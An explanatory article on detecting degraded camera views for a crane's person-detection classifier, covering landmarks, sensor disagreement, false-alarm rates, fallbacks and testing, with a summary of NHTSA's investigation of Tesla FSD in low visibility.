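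The experiment compares the detectors but does not show that the maximum-probability score is good enough for a crane. Part of the score's advantage comes from judging detectors by how well they predict whether the classifier is right, since the score is the classifier's own estimate of that. The score may also work less well with two labels than with 200, because the higher of two probabilities cannot fall below 0.5. The port would need to compare the methods on its own photographs, using those from some nights to choose the threshold and those from other nights to test it.

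### Landmarks and motion sensors

A camera that a forklift has knocked out of aim can deliver sharp, well-lit pictures that the classifier labels with high confidence. To detect this, a program can compare the picture with fixed landmarks:

1. Staff store a small patch of the reference picture around each of eight fixed objects, such as bollards and painted marks.
2. For each new picture, the program slides every patch over the area around its old position and finds the best match, after correcting for brightness and contrast.
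3. It records how far and in which direction each landmark has moved.

If all eight landmarks move about 13 pixels in the same direction, the camera has turned by 0.5°, the port's limit. If only one moves, something has probably covered it. If they move in a circle around the centre, the camera has rolled. The program has to check for this pattern separately, because movements on opposite sides cancel out in an average. If it cannot match any of the landmarks, it should raise an alarm. The landmarks must not stand on the same mast as the camera, or they could move with it and appear to stay still.

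Motion sensors also work in the dark. An accelerometer at rest measures the direction of gravity, so it can detect a camera that has tilted or rolled. A tilt of 1° changes one of its readings by about 1.7% of gravity. The accelerometer can't detect a turn about a vertical axis, which leaves the direction of gravity unchanged.

A gyroscope measures how fast the camera turns about each axis and registers a knock immediately. It is less useful for detecting slow drift, because small errors add up. A constant error of 0.01° per second becomes 36° after an hour. When the gyroscope registers a knock, the port can check the landmarks right away to measure how far the camera has moved.

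### Disagreement with another type of sensor

A second sensor can reveal a classifier's mistakes on images that look normal. In the earlier test with 1,000 people, the colour camera's classifier missed 50 and the thermal camera's missed 40, including 12 that both missed. The two classifiers would disagree about 66 people, which would expose 38 of the colour classifier's 50 mistakes.

Disagreement between the sensors does not show which one is wrong, so the crane should stop whenever either system reports a person, even though this causes more unnecessary stops. The sensors must record the scene at nearly the same moment, since a person walking at 1.5 metres per second can leave the area between two pictures taken a second apart.

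When both systems report that the quay is empty, their agreement is weak evidence that both sensors work. If a salt crust blocks the colour camera's view, both systems may still report "clear". The port could place a heated plate with a painted pattern in view of both cameras, and raise an alarm when either camera fails to detect it.

### How many alarms are real

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when degraded images are rare. Suppose 1% of images are degraded, and the monitor catches 90% of them and gives false alarms on 2% of good images. Out of 10,000 images:

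- 100 are degraded. The monitor catches 90, and 10 pass silently.
- 9,900 are good. The monitor gives a false alarm on 198.

Of the 288 alarms, 90 (about 31%) are real. If 10% of images were degraded, as in a bad winter month, about 83% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. The port therefore cannot judge a monitor by its share of real alarms without knowing how often images are degraded.

A stricter or looser limit changes both kinds of error. The table assumes again that 1% of images are degraded.

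| Alarm when contrast falls below this share of the reference | Degraded images caught | False alarms on good images | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 0.5% | 62% |
| 50% | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| 60% | 96% | 6% | 14% |

At one picture per second, a false-alarm rate of 2% means about 70 false alarms an hour. If a container move takes 60 pictures and the false alarms are independent, 70% of moves would have at least one. The port's limit of one unnecessary stop in 50 moves would require a rate of about 0.03% per picture. Requiring three flagged pictures in a row would remove many random alarms, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a white tarpaulin that looks like overexposure.

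The 10 degraded images that the monitor misses matter most if the classifier mislabels them. If the classifier mislabels 30% of degraded images, and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's, about 3 of the 10 will have the wrong label. But a monitor based on the classifier's confidence is most likely to miss images that the classifier confidently mislabels, so the number could be closer to 10.

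### Warning time and the choice of fallback

Waiting for three bad pictures also delays the alarm. If condensation hides the view just after a picture is taken, the third bad picture comes three seconds later. With the same processing time, stopping time and hoist speed as before, the load descends up to two metres, instead of one metre if a single bad picture triggers the alarm. A signaller who needed ten seconds to respond would add five metres, so the hoist should stop first and the signaller should then decide whether it can restart.

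A driver may need an alert before any obstacle is visible. Suppose a car travels at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, in fog that hides a stopped vehicle until it is 100 metres away (these figures are also invented). A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react covers about 73 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 70, so even an alert at the moment the vehicle appears would be too late. The system has to warn the driver, or slow the car, when the fog starts to limit visibility.

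A crane can usually hold its load safely, although wind may swing it and the crew must keep people from walking underneath. A car on a motorway has no equally safe response. If it stops in its lane in fog, another vehicle may hit it, and handing control to the driver works only if the driver is paying attention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes how people become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly. A driver may therefore need longer than usual to understand the situation after a warning.

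The port can match the fallback to the likely cause:

| What the monitors detect | Immediate response | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Too little light | Hoist stops, extra lamps switch on | Ten good pictures in a row |
| Drops or salt on the window | Hoist stops, washer and wiper start | Ten good pictures in a row |
| Camera out of aim | Hoist stops | Technician corrects the aim and checks the boundary |
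| Sensors disagree | Hoist stops | Signaller confirms that the area is empty |
| Unknown cause | Hoist stops | Signaller takes over until staff find the cause |

The limit for restarting should be stricter than the limit for stopping. If the crane stops when contrast falls below 50% of the reference and restarts at 51%, drifting mist could start and stop it every few seconds. A restart limit of 60% would prevent most of this.

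### The NHTSA investigation of Tesla

A US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, centres on missing and late warnings. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. In one crash, a Model Y killed a pedestrian, and the other three involved Model 3 cars, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation,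 dates the fatal crash to 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on that crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day.

On 18 March 2026, the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent, possibly related incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar surroundings, in which the software again missed the degradation or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

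Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. This suggests that the update would have made no difference in most of the cases. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also believed it might be missing some crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for them. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

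In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, the agency put 24 requests to Tesla, with answers due on 12 August. It asked for:

- the time between the first appearance of an obscured view, the system's recognition of it, the alert and the moment the system switches off;
- how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
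- the number of training and test images with fog, glare and dust, and the counts of correct and false alarms;
- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime;
- all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

NHTSA also asked for miles driven in each driving mode, but not for miles driven in fog or glare. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles cannot show how risky FSD is in poor visibility without knowing how many miles it drove in such conditions or how often human drivers crash in them.

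Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA agreed the next day and moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla's answers do not appear to have been made public by early December 2026, and there were no reports of a recall or a decision to close the case. In October, Digital Trends still described the engineering analysis as under way.

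Tesla may have replied confidentially, as it did in 2025. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one answer has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the agency's page for the case, nearly all either fully redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction.

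An engineering analysis shows that the agency considers the concern serious enough for closer study. The investigation is not a finding of defect, and the agency can still close the case without a recall.

### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Tesla's case for using only cameras is that an additional sensor can make the combined system worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information. For example, a coarse radar may not distinguish an overhead sign from an obstacle in the road, so a car that relies on it would brake for no reason. If the system is trained to disregard the radar in such cases, the radar may no longer help when there is a real obstacle. Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution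 radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed.

Tesla also says it has improved the cameras. According to NHTSA, the company stated in April 2025 that "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep its presentation on the method confidential. If the name means that the software uses the sensor's raw measurements, the method could recover detail that image processing discards, but not detail from overexposed pixels or contrast lost in fog.

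In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) repeats the company's claims of "25x better handling of safety critical cases" and improved speed handling in bad weather. We can't tell from either claim whether drivers in fog now get an earlier warning.

Critics argue that cars need a sensor that works in conditions where cameras fail. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls the camera-only system essentially blind in glare, fog or dust. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better than light, and it measures distance and relative speed directly. Lidar emits its own light, so it works in the dark, but dense fog scatters its laser pulses too. Electrek also rejects Musk's point about availability, because high-resolution radar is now common.

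The contents of the Tesla document "Radar Saves Us" are unknown, as Electrek acknowledges, so Electrek goes too far in saying that it almost certainly contains evidence that radar catches situations cameras miss. *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, is more careful. It notes that the document's title could be literal, ironic or about one specific technical case, and that radar has errors of its own, such as false reflections.

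The critics have the stronger argument about fog and dust, because a second camera-based system would lose the same contrast as the first. Musk's objection to coarse radar does not apply to high-resolution radar, as he accepted. But physics alone does not show that adding radar would reduce crashes overall, since it could also cause unnecessary braking, which is dangerous. To settle that, researchers would need to test the same car with and without a modern radar and count both missed obstacles and false braking.

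The alleged defect is that the system failed to detect a degraded view and warn the driver, which is a separate issue from the choice of sensor. Adding radar would not guarantee a warning when the cameras stopped working, and a car with only cameras could still measure its loss of contrast and slow down early.

### Testing monitors before release

The questions that NHTSA put to Tesla after the crashes would also make a good test plan before release. For the quayside camera, staff could begin with the accuracy of the classifier and the monitor together. They place a dummy in the working area, stage wet nights and record 1,000 independent pictures:

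| Classifier's label | Monitor accepts the picture | Monitor rejects the picture |
|---|---|---|
| "Occupied" (correct) | 640 | 60 |
| "Clear" (wrong) | 30 | 270 |

The monitor rejects 270 of the classifier's 300 mistakes, or 90%. But the combined system still misses the dummy in the other 30, which is 3% of pictures and three times the port's limit. The port would have to improve the classifier or the monitor, or stop using the crane on wet nights.

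Staff should then test how quickly the system responds when a condition begins. They spray the window or cover a lamp during a descent with a soft load and record when the view first deteriorates, when the monitor detects it, when the alarm sounds and when the hoist stops. The slowest responses matter more than the average. The test should include gradual changes, because a monitor that compares each picture with those from the previous hour may never detect salt that builds up over a week. Comparing each picture with a fixed reference avoids this problem.

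Staged tests contain far more degraded images than normal use, so they give a poor estimate of how often alarms will interrupt work. To get a better estimate, the port can run the monitor during a trial deployment without connecting it to the crane, and have staff check every alarm and a random sample of the accepted images. If the developers then raise a threshold to reduce false alarms, they should repeat the staged tests to measure how many more dangerous images get through.

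The last part of the test checks how signallers respond to the alarm. Signallers who expect an alarm will react faster than those who don't and are in the middle of a long shift, so staff should trigger some alarms without notice, with the crane locked. If the port replaces a siren with a yellow light because crews complain about the noise, it should repeat these trials before relying on the light.
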